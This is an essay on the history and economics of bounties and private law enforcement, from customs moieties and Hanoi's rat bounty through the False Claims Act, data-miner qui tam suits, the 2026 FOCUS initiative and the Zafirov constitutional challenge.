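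In 1873 the metal importer Phelps, Dodge & Company paid about $271,000 to settle charges that it had undervalued some of its goods. The unpaid duty was a tiny fraction of that sum, but an importer could lose a whole shipment over a false invoice, so the firm had a strong reason to settle. The officials who shared in the payment included Chester Arthur, the head of the New York customs house and a future president. Like the English informers, they could threaten a loss out of proportion to the offense and profit from the settlement, though this was not criminal extortion, because the merchants had broken the rules.

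Under an 1872 law, the Treasury hired John Sanborn, a private contractor, to find unpaid taxes and let him keep half of whatever he recovered. He obtained authority to pursue hundreds of railroad companies whose names came from a railway directory, without evidence that each had evaded tax. He collected about $427,000 and kept about $213,500. A House committee concluded in 1874 that the government's own collectors would have obtained most of the money through their ordinary work.

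The Sanborn contracts are therefore a clear case of claiming a reward for what is already known. If the committee was right, the government paid Sanborn half of the taxes he recovered and got very little extra detection in return. He also had no reason to concentrate on taxes that were hard to find, because he earned the same share of taxes that were about to be paid anyway.

Treasury Secretary William Richardson resigned over the scandal. Congress repealed the law that allowed the contracts and, in the Anti-Moiety Act of 1874, ended the customs officers' shares. The act also required the government to prove that an importer intended to cheat before it could seize goods for a false invoice.

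In *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo treats these reforms as part of a longer history of how American officials came to earn salaries. The book also covers criminal prosecution, land titles and naval bounties, as Ariens (2014) notes in a review. Parrillo distinguishes bounties, which rewarded an official for acting against someone, from fees that people paid for a service they wanted. Legislators had used bounties to get officials to enforce laws that the officials' neighbors resented.

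A Cato Institute review of Parrillo's book describes how bounties increased customs revenue while trust between merchants and officers collapsed, leaving a "cat and mouse" game of evasion. The loss of trust did serious harm because no government can inspect everybody. Most people have to report their income and pay their taxes without being forced to, and they are less willing to do so if they think the official wants them to make a mistake. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Parrillo argues that people cooperate only with a government they consider legitimate, and that bounties made it seem less legitimate.

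This objection is strongest for officials who deal repeatedly with the same people. It is weaker for an accomplice who reports a single hidden fraud, since there may be no cooperation to lose. But a salaried official earns the same whether or not he finds anything, so he may not look very hard.

### Rats in Hanoi and cobras in Delhi

In 1902, the French colonial government of Hanoi offered the public one cent for each rat, as the historian Michael Vann recounts in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). Rats had flourished in the sewers the French built under their part of the city, and officials feared plague. They first hired men to kill the rats in the sewers, but the rats kept coming even when the hunters were killing thousands a day.

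To avoid handling whole carcasses, officials asked people to bring only the tails. They soon noticed live rats without tails. Some hunters were cutting off the tails and letting the animals go so they could produce more rats. Others brought in rats from outside the city, and health inspectors discovered people raising them on the outskirts. The government abandoned the bounty.

A tail showed that someone had caught a rat, but not that the rat was dead or had come from Hanoi. Requiring the whole body would have stopped hunters from releasing the rats they caught, but it would not have stopped the farms. A farmed rat's carcass would have earned the same reward as a wild one's, and breeding is profitable whenever the reward is higher than the cost of raising the animal.

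In the better-known version of this story, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, and residents began breeding cobras to collect the money. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the tale in *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001). British authorities in India did pay rewards for killing venomous snakes, but the usual retellings cite no official report, date or court case for the Delhi farms. Hanoi is the better example because Vann worked from colonial records.

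### The False Claims Act of 1863

When the Civil War began, the Union army needed supplies quickly and had few people to check them. Officers "accepted almost every offer and paid almost any price," according to a passage quoted in Finch McCranie's *History of the False Claims Act*. Congress first considered subjecting contractors to martial law, but in March 1863 it instead passed the False Claims Act, which combined criminal punishment with civil suits that private individuals could bring.

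A contractor who lost a civil suit owed double the government's damages, plus $2,000 for each false claim. The relator received half of the total. If a contractor overcharged the army by $10,000 through five false invoices, he would owe $20,000 in doubled damages and $10,000 in penalties. The relator and the government would each receive $15,000, which more than covered the government's loss.

The relator paid for the case and ran it. He could not drop it without the consent of the judge and the government's local attorney, which made a secret settlement harder to arrange. Senator Jacob Howard, who sponsored the bill, described the method as "setting a rogue to catch a rogue." He hoped to tempt one member of a conspiracy to betray the others, which was sensible because an accomplice knows things that an inspector can't learn from an invoice.

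But the law did not limit suits to accomplices or to people with private knowledge. Someone who had read about a fraud in the newspaper could also sue.

### *Marcus v. Hess* and the amendments of 1943

In the 1930s a group of electrical contractors around Pittsburgh agreed in advance who would win the work on public projects. The chosen firm submitted an inflated bid, and the others bid even higher. Local governments awarded the contracts, but much of the money came from the federal Public Works Administration. Federal prosecutors indicted the contractors, who did not contest the charges and paid $54,000 in fines.

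Morris Marcus then sued them under the False Claims Act. He won $203,000 in doubled damages and $112,000 in penalties for 56 projects. Half of the $315,000 total would go to him. The Justice Department objected that he had simply copied the indictment, which anyone could read.

In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled for Marcus. Justice Hugo Black wrote that nothing in the Act required a relator to supply new information. Even if Marcus had discovered nothing, his suit would bring the government about $150,000 after his share, nearly three times the criminal fines. The Court also quoted an older opinion's view that such suits compare with ordinary prosecution "as the enterprising privateer does to the slow-going public vessel."

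Black had a point, because finding a fraud and recovering the money are different services. Marcus had taken on the risk and expense of a civil case that the government had not brought. Still, a half share was very generous if he had only copied the charges, since the Justice Department could have filed the same suit and kept all $315,000. Rewarding copied charges also encourages a race to file after every indictment, which someone with no evidence of their own may win.

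Attorney General Francis Biddle asked Congress to abolish qui tam suits under the Act. The House agreed, but the Senate wanted to keep them in some form, and in December 1943 Congress restricted them instead. Courts could no longer hear a suit based on information the government already had when the relator sued. The relator had to hand over his evidence, and the Justice Department then had 60 days to decide whether to take over the case.

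Congress also cut the relator's reward to at most 10 percent of the recovery if the government took over the suit and 25 percent if it did not, with no minimum. For the contractor with five false invoices, the relator's share fell from $15,000 to at most $3,000 or $7,500, respectively.

The rule on information did more damage than the smaller shares. It stopped people from copying indictments, but it applied even if the relator had given the government the information, and even if officials had done nothing with it. A clerk who reported a false invoice to an inspector could lose the right to sue over it. A forgotten letter in an agency's files could also bar a suit, and the relator had no way to check for one before paying a lawyer. Relators brought very few suits until Congress rewrote the law in 1986.

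## Economists on private enforcement from 1974 to 1980

Three decades after Congress cut back the False Claims Act, the University of Chicago economists Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed extending private enforcement to much more of the law, including ordinary crime. They wrote *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* to find a way to prevent bribery. If an offender faces a $10,000 fine and the officer who caught him earns a salary, the officer gains nothing by collecting the fine. A $500 bribe therefore leaves both men better off, and the offender escapes most of his punishment.

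Becker and Stigler proposed letting private people and firms investigate offenses, prosecute them and keep the whole fine. A bounty hunter who can get $10,000 in court has no reason to drop the case for $500, and an offender who pays him $10,000 to drop it has still lost as much as the law intended. The English informers could settle for less because many kept only half the penalty. A hunter who lost in court would pay the defendant's legal costs, which should discourage weak cases.

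The scheme also allows collusion. An offender about to be caught could turn himself in and collect his own fine. If the law refused to pay offenders, he could have a friend sue first, as English offenders did.

### Why a high fine can attract too many hunters

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, which they published as an article in 1975, made a more basic objection. A fine works as a deterrent through its expected value, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To make offenders bear the full cost of the harm they do, the government needs

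fine = harm / probability of detection

If a violation does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch every violator, the fine should be $1,000. If they catch one in ten, the fine should be $10,000. Catching one in ten is much cheaper, so a sensible government prefers a high fine and few investigators.

If hunters keep the fine, it becomes their payment for catching a violator. The government set the fine at $10,000 so that it could spend less on investigation, but a high fine also attracts more hunters. They keep joining until the cost of catching one more violator equals the fine.

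Suppose violators get harder to find as more are caught, so the average cost of a conviction is $25,000 times the share caught. A public agency that catches 10 percent of violators spends an average of $2,500 per conviction. Hunters who earn $10,000 per conviction will keep searching until they catch 40 percent.

| | Fine | Detection rate | Expected fine | Search cost per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
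| Public agency | $10,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $250 |
| Hunters, same fine | $10,000 | 40% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Hunters, lower fine | $5,000 | 20% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With hunters and a $10,000 fine, the expected fine is four times the harm, which deters too much if some violations are worth committing. A driver who double-parks outside a hospital in an emergency might gain $2,000 while costing other people $1,000. He would do it if the expected fine were $1,000, but not if it were $4,000. Halving the fine corrects the deterrence, but society still spends four times as much on searching as it would with the agency.

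Landes and Posner saw signs that legislatures understood this. The Internal Revenue Service had repeatedly told Congress that another dollar spent on enforcement would bring in far more than a dollar of tax, but Congress kept declining to provide the money. The agency's rewards for informers could not exceed 10 percent of the extra tax collected. The limits on the budget and the rewards make sense if the aim is to avoid spending too much on enforcement, though they look foolish if the aim is to catch every evader whose tax exceeds the cost of catching him. Congress may also have had other reasons, such as voters' dislike of tax collectors.

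Bounty hunters also have no reason to use discretion. Most laws forbid some conduct that their drafters never meant to stop, and police officers and building inspectors overlook much of it. A hunter would prosecute any violation that paid. On the other hand, officials can abuse discretion by prosecuting the government's opponents and sparing its friends, while hunters would pursue both.

### Why hunters can also do too little

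Polinsky (1979) found the opposite failure in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, which appeared in final form in 1980. Hunters have to cover their costs, whereas a government can enforce a law at a loss. If a violation does enough harm, the government may want to deter almost everybody. But when almost nobody breaks the law, there are hardly any fines to collect, so hunters can't cover their costs.

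In one of his examples, converted to dollars, everyone has $100,000, so that is the largest possible fine. Each person has an opportunity to break the law, and the gain from doing so is equally likely to be any amount up to $100,000. People break the law if their gain is larger than the expected fine. Catching every violator would cost $25,000 per member of the population, and catching half of them would cost half as much.

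If hunters catch a share *p* of violators, the expected fine is *p* × $100,000, and a share 1 − *p* of the population still breaks the law. Per member of the population, the hunters break even when

*p* × (1 − *p*) × $100,000 = *p* × $25,000

This gives *p* = 75 percent however harmful the violation is, although the best detection rate depends on the harm. Raising *p* by one percentage point costs $250 per person and deters one person in a hundred, so it is worthwhile if each person deterred saves society at least $25,000, after subtracting the gain that person gives up.

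| Harm per violation | Best detection rate | Hunters' detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 55% | 75% |
| $100,000 | 75% | 75% |
| $120,000 | 95% | 75% |

At the 95 percent rate in the last row, fines would bring in $4,750 per person and enforcement would cost $23,750. A government could pay the difference from taxes, but hunters would stop long before reaching that rate. If the harm is below $62,500, the hunters waste so much that the government does better to set the fine at zero and accept the violations.

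Whether there is too much or too little enforcement depends largely on three assumptions. The most important is how the harm compares with the offender's wealth. If that wealth doesn't limit the fine, high fines can attract too many hunters. But once the fine takes everything the offender owns, greater harm justifies more searching without raising the hunters' pay, so there can be too little enforcement.

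The second is how enforcement costs change as violations become rare. Landes and Posner assume that the cost of enforcement shrinks along with the number of violations, so hunters can make a living from the few that remain. Polinsky assumes that catching a given share of violators costs the same however few there are. He compares this to posting police officers on street corners, whom the city must pay even on a day without crime. Inspecting for hidden violations seems closer to Polinsky's assumption, because the inspector has to examine the innocent too.

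The third assumption is that the alternative to hunters is an ideal public agency. Landes and Posner make this comparison but say it doesn't prove that a real agency would do better than hunters. An agency that catches 2 percent of violators because its budget is tiny may be worse than hunters who catch too many. Polinsky allows public enforcement to cost more than private enforcement, and finds that public enforcement is still better in most cases if the harm is large enough.

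### Separating the reward from the fine

The government could avoid some of these problems by paying hunters a bounty that differs from the fine. In the first example, it could keep the $10,000 fine but pay only $2,500 for each conviction. Hunters would then catch 10 percent of violators, as the agency did. Polinsky proves that when hunters compete, some bounty can always bring detection to the best level or very near it.

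But this brings back the bribery that Becker and Stigler wanted to prevent, because any private payment between $2,500 and $10,000 would suit both sides. Garoupa and Klerman (2010) model this problem in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* and find that bribery will be common if only one hunter knows about an offense, but that a bribe is useless if many know, because another hunter can still prosecute. Bribery is therefore most likely for hidden offenses, which are also the ones for which governments most need hunters.

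A bounty larger than the fine can also tempt people to stage violations. In Polinsky's example, the government would have to pay $500,000 per violator, five times the largest fine, to reach 95 percent detection. Two friends could then stage a violation, pay the $100,000 fine and collect the $500,000 bounty. Landes and Posner doubted that private enforcers would frame innocent people more often than the police do, because a true accusation usually costs less to prove than a false one. London's thief-takers are a reason to be less confident, because they prepared the evidence before the crime took place.

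Licensing a single hunter would not help much. A monopolist loses a potential fine with each person it deters, so in the same example it stops at a detection rate of 37.5 percent. Its rate stays below 50 percent however large the bounty. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on monopoly enforcement, strengthens the argument that a monopolist avoids strong deterrence to protect its income.

### Racing for the same prize

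When only the first finder gets paid, hunters may duplicate each other's work. Landes and Posner imagine a violation that does $9 of harm and costs $1 to prosecute, with a fine of $10. Whoever files first makes a $9 profit. If ten hunters each spend $1 for an equal chance at the fine, each breaks even on average, and together they spend $10 on a case that one of them could have prosecuted for $1. Giving the victim the sole right to sue avoids this race, but it doesn't help when a violation has no identifiable victim or has thousands who each lost a few cents.

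Duplication can be useful when a hunter might miss the problem. If each hunter has a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw, a second hunter raises the chance that somebody finds it from 50 to 75 percent. But each rival makes the search less attractive. If a $10,000 prize goes to one of the finders at random, a lone hunter expects $5,000, a hunter with one rival $3,750, and a hunter with nine rivals about $1,000.

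In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) analyze such contests when hunters have different search costs. They find that a single prize gives the best chance of a find, although the sponsor may do better by splitting it once the payout is counted. Inviting more people can lower the chance of a find, because hunters with higher costs drop out in response to the added competition.

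Bug bounties have both problems. About 30 to 40 percent of submissions are duplicates, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), and hunters have learned to rush to new programs with easier bugs. Cheaper searching should attract more hunters, and *MobileCybench* (2026) reports that submissions have more than doubled since early 2026 as AI agents have made reports cheaper to produce.

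### Unpaid work and unpaid goodwill

A reward affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers for their students' test scores. Those teachers may put more effort into teaching basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

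In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, all of a worker's tasks compete for the same attention. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for paying by results on the others, and a fixed wage can be best even when some of the work can be measured well. An inspector who earns a bonus for each proven violation has less reason to help firms comply. Their remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. That supports paying outside hunters for each find while keeping salaries for the staff who decide what to repair and check that repairs work. It also suggests that giving those staff the same bounties would be a mistake.

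Offering money may also drive away people who would have helped for free. That would matter because, as Gersbach and colleagues show, each hunter's chance of winning the prize shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows, so even an unlimited crowd is certain to find the flaw only if some people can search at no cost or enjoy searching.

The evidence on whether payment discourages volunteers is mixed, and most of it comes from outside law enforcement. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli students collect donations for charity. Students promised 1 percent of what they raised collected less than students promised nothing. Those promised 10 percent collected more than the 1 percent group, but no more than the unpaid students. By contrast, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed field studies in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013) and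 found that 18 of 19 incentives increased donations. The £100 reward for London highway robbers also coincided with many more prosecutions, though trial records can't show how many people stopped helping because they despised "blood money." A token payment seems the riskiest choice, since it may insult volunteers without attracting professionals.

### A disaster the offender cannot pay for

Suppose 100 chemical plants can each save $2 million a year by leaving out a safeguard. A plant without it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs society $10 billion, so its expected harm is $10 million a year. Each plant is worth $20 million.

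A fine imposed after the disaster would barely affect the owners' decision. Under the formula, the fine would be at least $10 billion, 500 times what the plant is worth. Even if detection were certain, the owners would expect to lose only $20,000 a year (one thousandth of $20 million) while saving $2 million. Hunters would also have nothing to report until after the disaster.

The government can do better by fining plants for the missing safeguard before anything goes wrong. A $20 million fine deters owners if hunters catch more than 10 percent of violators. But suppose inspecting all 100 plants well enough to reach that rate costs $5 million a year. With one violator left, hunters can expect only about $2 million in fines. They cover their costs only if about three plants are breaking the rule. Three such plants impose $30 million of expected harm each year, so taxpayers would gain by paying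 for the inspections themselves.

If each plant were worth only $1 million, no fine would deter the owners, because even one who was certain to be caught would come out $1 million ahead. The government would then need another penalty, such as closure or prison, or it could make owners carry enough insurance to pay the fine, as fine-insured bounties would. Closure and prison produce no fine to share, so someone else would have to pay the hunter.

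## The False Claims Act since 1986

Congress revived relators' suits in 1986 by undoing most of the restrictions it had placed on the False Claims Act in 1943. A contractor who loses now owes three times the government's damages instead of twice, plus a penalty for each false claim, which inflation adjustments have raised to at least about $14,000. The relator normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the government takes over the suit and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't.

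The contractor who overcharged the army by $10,000 through five false invoices would today owe $30,000 in tripled damages and about $70,000 in penalties. A relator who won without the government's help would receive $25,000 to $30,000, up from at most $7,500 under the 1943 rules. Defendants who settle usually pay less. *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* (Giampetruzzi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) mentions settlements in which cooperating companies paid 1.5 to 1.96 times the damages.

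The contractor and the relator could both gain from a secret settlement, so the relator can't drop the suit without written consent from the court and the Attorney General.

### Brook Jackson's suit, step by step

Brook Jackson's case over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial went through almost every stage of the modern procedure. Ventavia, a company that ran three of the trial's sites, hired her in September 2020 to oversee them. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules and recommended that they stop enrolling patients until they fixed the problems. After about two weeks she took her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day, as Judge Willett (2026) recounts in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. United States*.

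In January 2021 Jackson filed her complaint under seal, so the court kept it secret and only the government received a copy. The law gives the government 60 days to investigate, but judges can extend the period, and it often lasts years, according to LexBlog's *DOJ's New FOCUS Initiative Addresses Rising Number of FCA Qui Tam Cases* (2026). Investigators can use the time to gather records and question witnesses before the company learns about the suit.

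The government then decides whether to join. If it does, it takes primary responsibility for the case, and the relator remains a party. In recent years it has pursued about 22 percent of qui tam suits, according to the Department of Justice's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026). The government declined to join Jackson's suit, so the court unsealed her complaint and she went on alone against Ventavia, Pfizer and Icon, the company that managed the trial for Pfizer.

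A judge dismissed the first version of her case but later let her try again with a broader theory, which alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data and that the agency would not have authorized the vaccine without it. This time the government joined the suit to end it. It argued that her claims had no merit and conflicted with public health policy, and that answering the parties' demands for evidence would burden several agencies. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, and on November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal.

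The Supreme Court upheld the government's power to seek dismissal of whistleblower suits in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). Jesse Polansky, a doctor, had accused a company that advised hospitals on billing of helping them overcharge Medicare. The government declined to join the case, let it run for years and then asked the court to dismiss it, saying the work outweighed the likely recovery. The justices ruled that the government may join a case late to seek its dismissal, and that judges should grant a reasonable request in all but exceptional cases.

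Jackson's case also illustrates the main objection to that power, which is that a relator's right to sue is least secure when the case would embarrass the government or disrupt something it wants to buy. The government may well have been right about her claims, but it had agreed to buy the vaccine, and its own agency had authorized it. Jackson also lost her separate claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation, because the judges found that she had not adequately alleged that she had engaged in activity the Act protects or that Ventavia knew about it. An employee who goes to a regulator before talking to a lawyer may therefore lose a job and have no remedy under the Act.

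### Old abuses and present rules

Several features of the modern Act correspond closely to earlier abuses.

| Earlier abuse | Rule today | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copying charges that were already public, as Morris Marcus did | The public disclosure bar, under which courts dismiss suits that repeat allegations from the news or from certain federal proceedings and reports | Raw data on a government website is a hard case |
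| Copying another informer's case | The first-to-file rule, under which only the government may bring a related suit while the first is pending | A thin early complaint can hold up a better one |
| Secret settlements and sham suits | The government sees every complaint, and nobody can drop one without its consent | A relator can still take money before filing |
| Causing the offense | A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and one convicted of a crime for taking part gets nothing | An insider can wait while a fraud grows |
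| Binding the government to an informer's decisions | The government can take over the case or have it dismissed | The government can dismiss a case that embarrasses it |

The public disclosure bar replaced the 1943 rule that barred suits over anything the government already knew. Judges now look at whether the allegations were public, so Marcus would probably lose today, but a clerk who privately reports a false invoice to an inspector can still sue. The bar exempts an original source, meaning someone whose independent knowledge adds something important to the public facts.

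The first-to-file rule keeps a contractor from defending several copies of the same suit. It does less to prevent the duplicated effort that worried Landes and Posner. Because the first complaint is sealed, a second relator can't look it up and may spend months investigating a fraud that someone else has already reported. The rule also gives relators a reason to file quickly, which can lead them to file before they have checked their evidence.

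Congress dealt with harassment more cautiously. The seal keeps an accusation secret while the government investigates, and fraud complaints must give specific details. A relator who continues without the government may have to pay the defendant's legal costs, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous, vexatious or brought mainly to harass. Becker and Stigler wanted every losing bounty hunter to pay these costs, which would deter more bad suits but also frighten off employees with good evidence and modest savings.

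### The record year of 2025

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, surpassing the previous record of 980, set the year before. Settlements and judgments that year exceeded $6.8 billion, the most in the Act's history, and $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam cases, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments since 1986 total more than $85 billion.

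The government may never collect much of the 2025 total, because defendants have appealed three court judgments worth more than $2.8 billion together. Those three are among six cases that account for nearly 60 percent of the total, according to the law firm Covington. Without the three judgments, the total would be about $4 billion, still well above the $3.1 billion for 2024.

The largest judgment, about $1.6 billion, is against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, over its promotion of HIV drugs. Two relators won it in a suit begun in 2012, after the government declined to join. Cases that the government declined brought in 43 percent of all qui tam recoveries in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2024. But the Janssen judgment and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark, both on appeal, make up more than four fifths of the 2025 recoveries from declined cases, so the increase does not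 show that relators have become much better at winning alone.

The relators' rewards came to about $330 million, or 6 percent of qui tam recoveries, although the Act normally promises at least 15 percent. This is partly because relators don't collect until appeals are over, as TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* notes, but leaving out the Janssen and Caremark judgments raises the figure only to just under 10 percent. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) suggests two other causes. Relators and the Justice Department may still be arguing over some shares, and some settlements cover far more than the relator reported.

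We also can't use the year's recoveries to judge the year's new suits, because most of the money comes from suits that relators filed years earlier. Health care cases brought in $5.7 billion of the recoveries, but 798 of the 1,297 new suits concerned neither health care nor defense.

### What studies of the rewards have found

A large recovery may come from a fraud that would have been exposed even without a reward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked for evidence that rewards help expose fraud by studying 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They compared health care, where employees can often bring qui tam suits because the government pays so many of the bills, with other industries, where employees usually can't. In the version they published in 2010, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere.

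The gap is large, and it is what we would expect if money encourages people to come forward. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, such as its detailed billing records and the professional duties its staff often have to patients. But many other industries have careful records and professional codes too, so these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied whether whistleblower suits deter fraud. He identified types of Medicare billing that successful suits had challenged, then compared later spending on them with spending on similar care that the suits did not involve. He estimated that suits that settled for about $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by changing how doctors and hospitals billed.

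If that estimate is roughly right, the money recovered is the smaller part of the Act's value, and relators, who receive a share of it, are paid for only a small part of what they achieve. But Leder-Luis studied successful suits over large and expensive practices, so multiplying all $85 billion by ten isn't justified. Some of the savings may also come from doctors who gave up legitimate treatments for fear of being sued.

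David Freeman Engstrom examined the quality of cases using data on about 4,000 qui tam suits from 1986 to 2011. Suits that the government joined nearly always ended in a payment, while most of those it declined produced nothing. Government lawyers may be good at picking strong cases, or defendants may settle once they face the government's investigators and lawyers. These explanations are hard to separate because the government would put its resources into the cases it thinks it can win.

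All three studies draw mainly on a period when the typical relator was an insider, so they provide much less evidence about people who have never worked for the company they sue.

### Data miners

Data miners are relators who have no inside knowledge and find suspected fraud by analyzing public data. They brought over 45 percent of the qui tam suits filed from fiscal 2024 onward, according to the Department of Justice. Relators of all kinds filed 980 suits in fiscal 2024, 1,297 in fiscal 2025 and over 780 in roughly the first seven months of fiscal 2026. Of these 3,057 suits, other relators filed at most about 1,680, or 650 a year. That is close to the yearly average for all relators between 2010 and 2023, so data miners probably account for nearly all of the growth in suits.

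Many of them started with loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses during the pandemic and usually forgave the debt. A business could borrow two and a half months' payroll, counting no more than $100,000 of annual pay for each employee, so the limit was about $20,800 per employee. A bakery that listed four employees on its application, for example, should have received no more than about $83,000. If it received $200,000, a simple program can find its loan and every other one like it in the data the Small Business Administration published on borrowers.

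The bakery may have lied, or a bank clerk may have typed 4 instead of 14. To win, the relator has to show that the claim was false and that the bakery knew it was, deliberately ignored the truth, or was reckless about it. An insider might have an email from the owner that proves both, but a data miner usually has only the number.

Courts have sometimes rejected cases for this reason. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a data miner's suit against Baylor Scott & White, a Texas hospital chain that used higher-paying diagnosis codes more often than its rivals. The judges thought the figures were equally consistent with the chain having been quicker to follow Medicare's new coding guidance.

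Outsiders can also find real problems. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute settled allegations about its research grants, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*. The relator in that case was reportedly an independent molecular biologist who reads scientific papers online looking for errors and misconduct. His evidence was public, but few people had the skill or patience to notice the problems in it.

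### What AI changes for data miners

AI makes it cheaper to search the data and write the complaint. Suppose the bakery would owe $600,000, three times its loan, and the relator would get 15 percent, or $90,000. With a 2 percent chance of success, the suit is worth an average of $1,800 to the relator. Nobody would file if preparing it cost $5,000 in lawyer's time. If AI cuts that cost to $500, filing becomes profitable even though 49 of every 50 such suits will fail, and the government and the defendants pay most of the cost of those 49.

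Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, interviewed lawyers who already see something like this. Scott Marrah of the law firm Reed Smith said allegations that once would have filled a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor, said his old colleagues were "being deluged." Others feared that well-funded data miners would continue their lawsuits after the government declined to join, which would be very expensive for the defendants.

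These lawyers defend companies, and some are getting more work from the surge, so they are not neutral. But in one of Marrah's examples, the government, not a data miner, misread data that made his client look unusual and sent a subpoena. It seems to have dropped the matter once the client explained. A private relator who could receive up to 30 percent of the recovery may be harder to persuade.

Chakravarty, Chou and Danilewitz, in *DOJ's New FOCUS Initiative Solicits More Qui Tam Filings*, describe a relator who used fairly simple public data to report their client and a series of other borrowers. Their client settled. They sensibly conclude that even small frauds can attract the government's attention when a data miner reports them in bulk. An insider at one small company could rarely earn enough from a suit to make it worthwhile, so data miners may be catching a kind of fraud that the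 Act used to miss.

It is less clear how often data miners are right. The Department of Justice counts about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic loans and related programs, worth more than $850 million. The department started over three quarters of those cases itself, using detailed data that the public can't see. It infers that qui tam suits in this area succeed less often. That is plausible, but calculating success rates would also require knowing how many cases the department and private plaintiffs each began, and many data miners' suits may still be under seal.

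### The FOCUS initiative

On April 30, 2026, the Justice Department announced Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics (FOCUS), an initiative to direct its attention to the better data miners who file qui tam complaints. Data miners can meet with government lawyers to explain how their methods work and why their signals point to fraud. The meetings are optional, but the department will give priority to people who have checked their claims before filing and understand the rules of the program they are investigating. Attendees should be ready to explain how they validate their findings, according to the department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*.

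Under the guidance, data miners should consider innocent explanations before they sue, and support their figures with other evidence that the defendant knew a claim was false. In the bakery's case, a data miner might check the loan file against public records of how many people worked there. An unrelated record showing four employees would make a typing error much less likely.

Under FOCUS, the department can read a careless complaint last, but it can't stop anyone from filing one, and even a neglected complaint has to go through the seal period. WilmerHale points to two stronger tools. The department can oppose dismissal of a suit under the public disclosure bar, which would help a data miner it trusts. It can also use its power under *Polansky* to move to dismiss a bad suit.

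The second tool would change data miners' incentives more, because they earn nothing from a dismissed suit and would not pay to file one they expected to be dismissed. But the department has to explain each dismissal to a judge, and the relator has a right to a hearing. Writing a hundred motions also takes time away from investigating fraud. Requiring a small deposit from relators who file many suits, and returning it whenever the government finds a complaint worth investigating, would deter bulk filing with less work for the department, although Congress would have to authorize it.

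### The constitutional challenge and *Zafirov*

The future of all these suits depends on a dispute about presidential power. Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power (the Vesting Clause), requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed (the Take Care Clause), and allows only the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers of the United States (the Appointments Clause). A relator may sue in the government's name after filing a complaint, without being appointed by anyone.

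In the *Polansky* case, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits under Article II. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider those arguments in an appropriate case. Defendants have often raised the issue since.

Defendants have won one constitutional challenge to the Act's qui tam provisions. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov sued her employer, Florida Medical Associates, and related companies over alleged Medicare fraud. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case in 2024. She held that a relator is an officer of the United States, because a relator holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law, and that nobody had properly appointed Zafirov. She was the first judge to strike down the modern Act's qui tam provisions as unconstitutional.

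The Eleventh Circuit reversed her decision on September 1, 2026. An officer must hold a continuing position, and the judges concluded that a relator does not. Sievert, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Tick Tock*, set out their reasons:

- A relator's role ends with the case.
- It is occasional work, even if one case takes years.
- A relator earns at most a single payment that depends on winning, and receives no salary.
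- The role belongs to the relator personally, and nobody else can succeed to it as they would to an office.

According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, the Eleventh Circuit judges compared relators to a surgeon in an 1879 Supreme Court case. The government paid the surgeon for each pension applicant he examined, and he was not an officer either.

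That was enough to decide the Appointments Clause question, so the court didn't consider whether relators exercise significant authority. It sent the case back to Judge Mizelle to rule on the Vesting and Take Care Clauses. The arguments under both clauses depend on how much control the president keeps over a suit. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* notes that control dominated the oral argument but hardly features in the decision.

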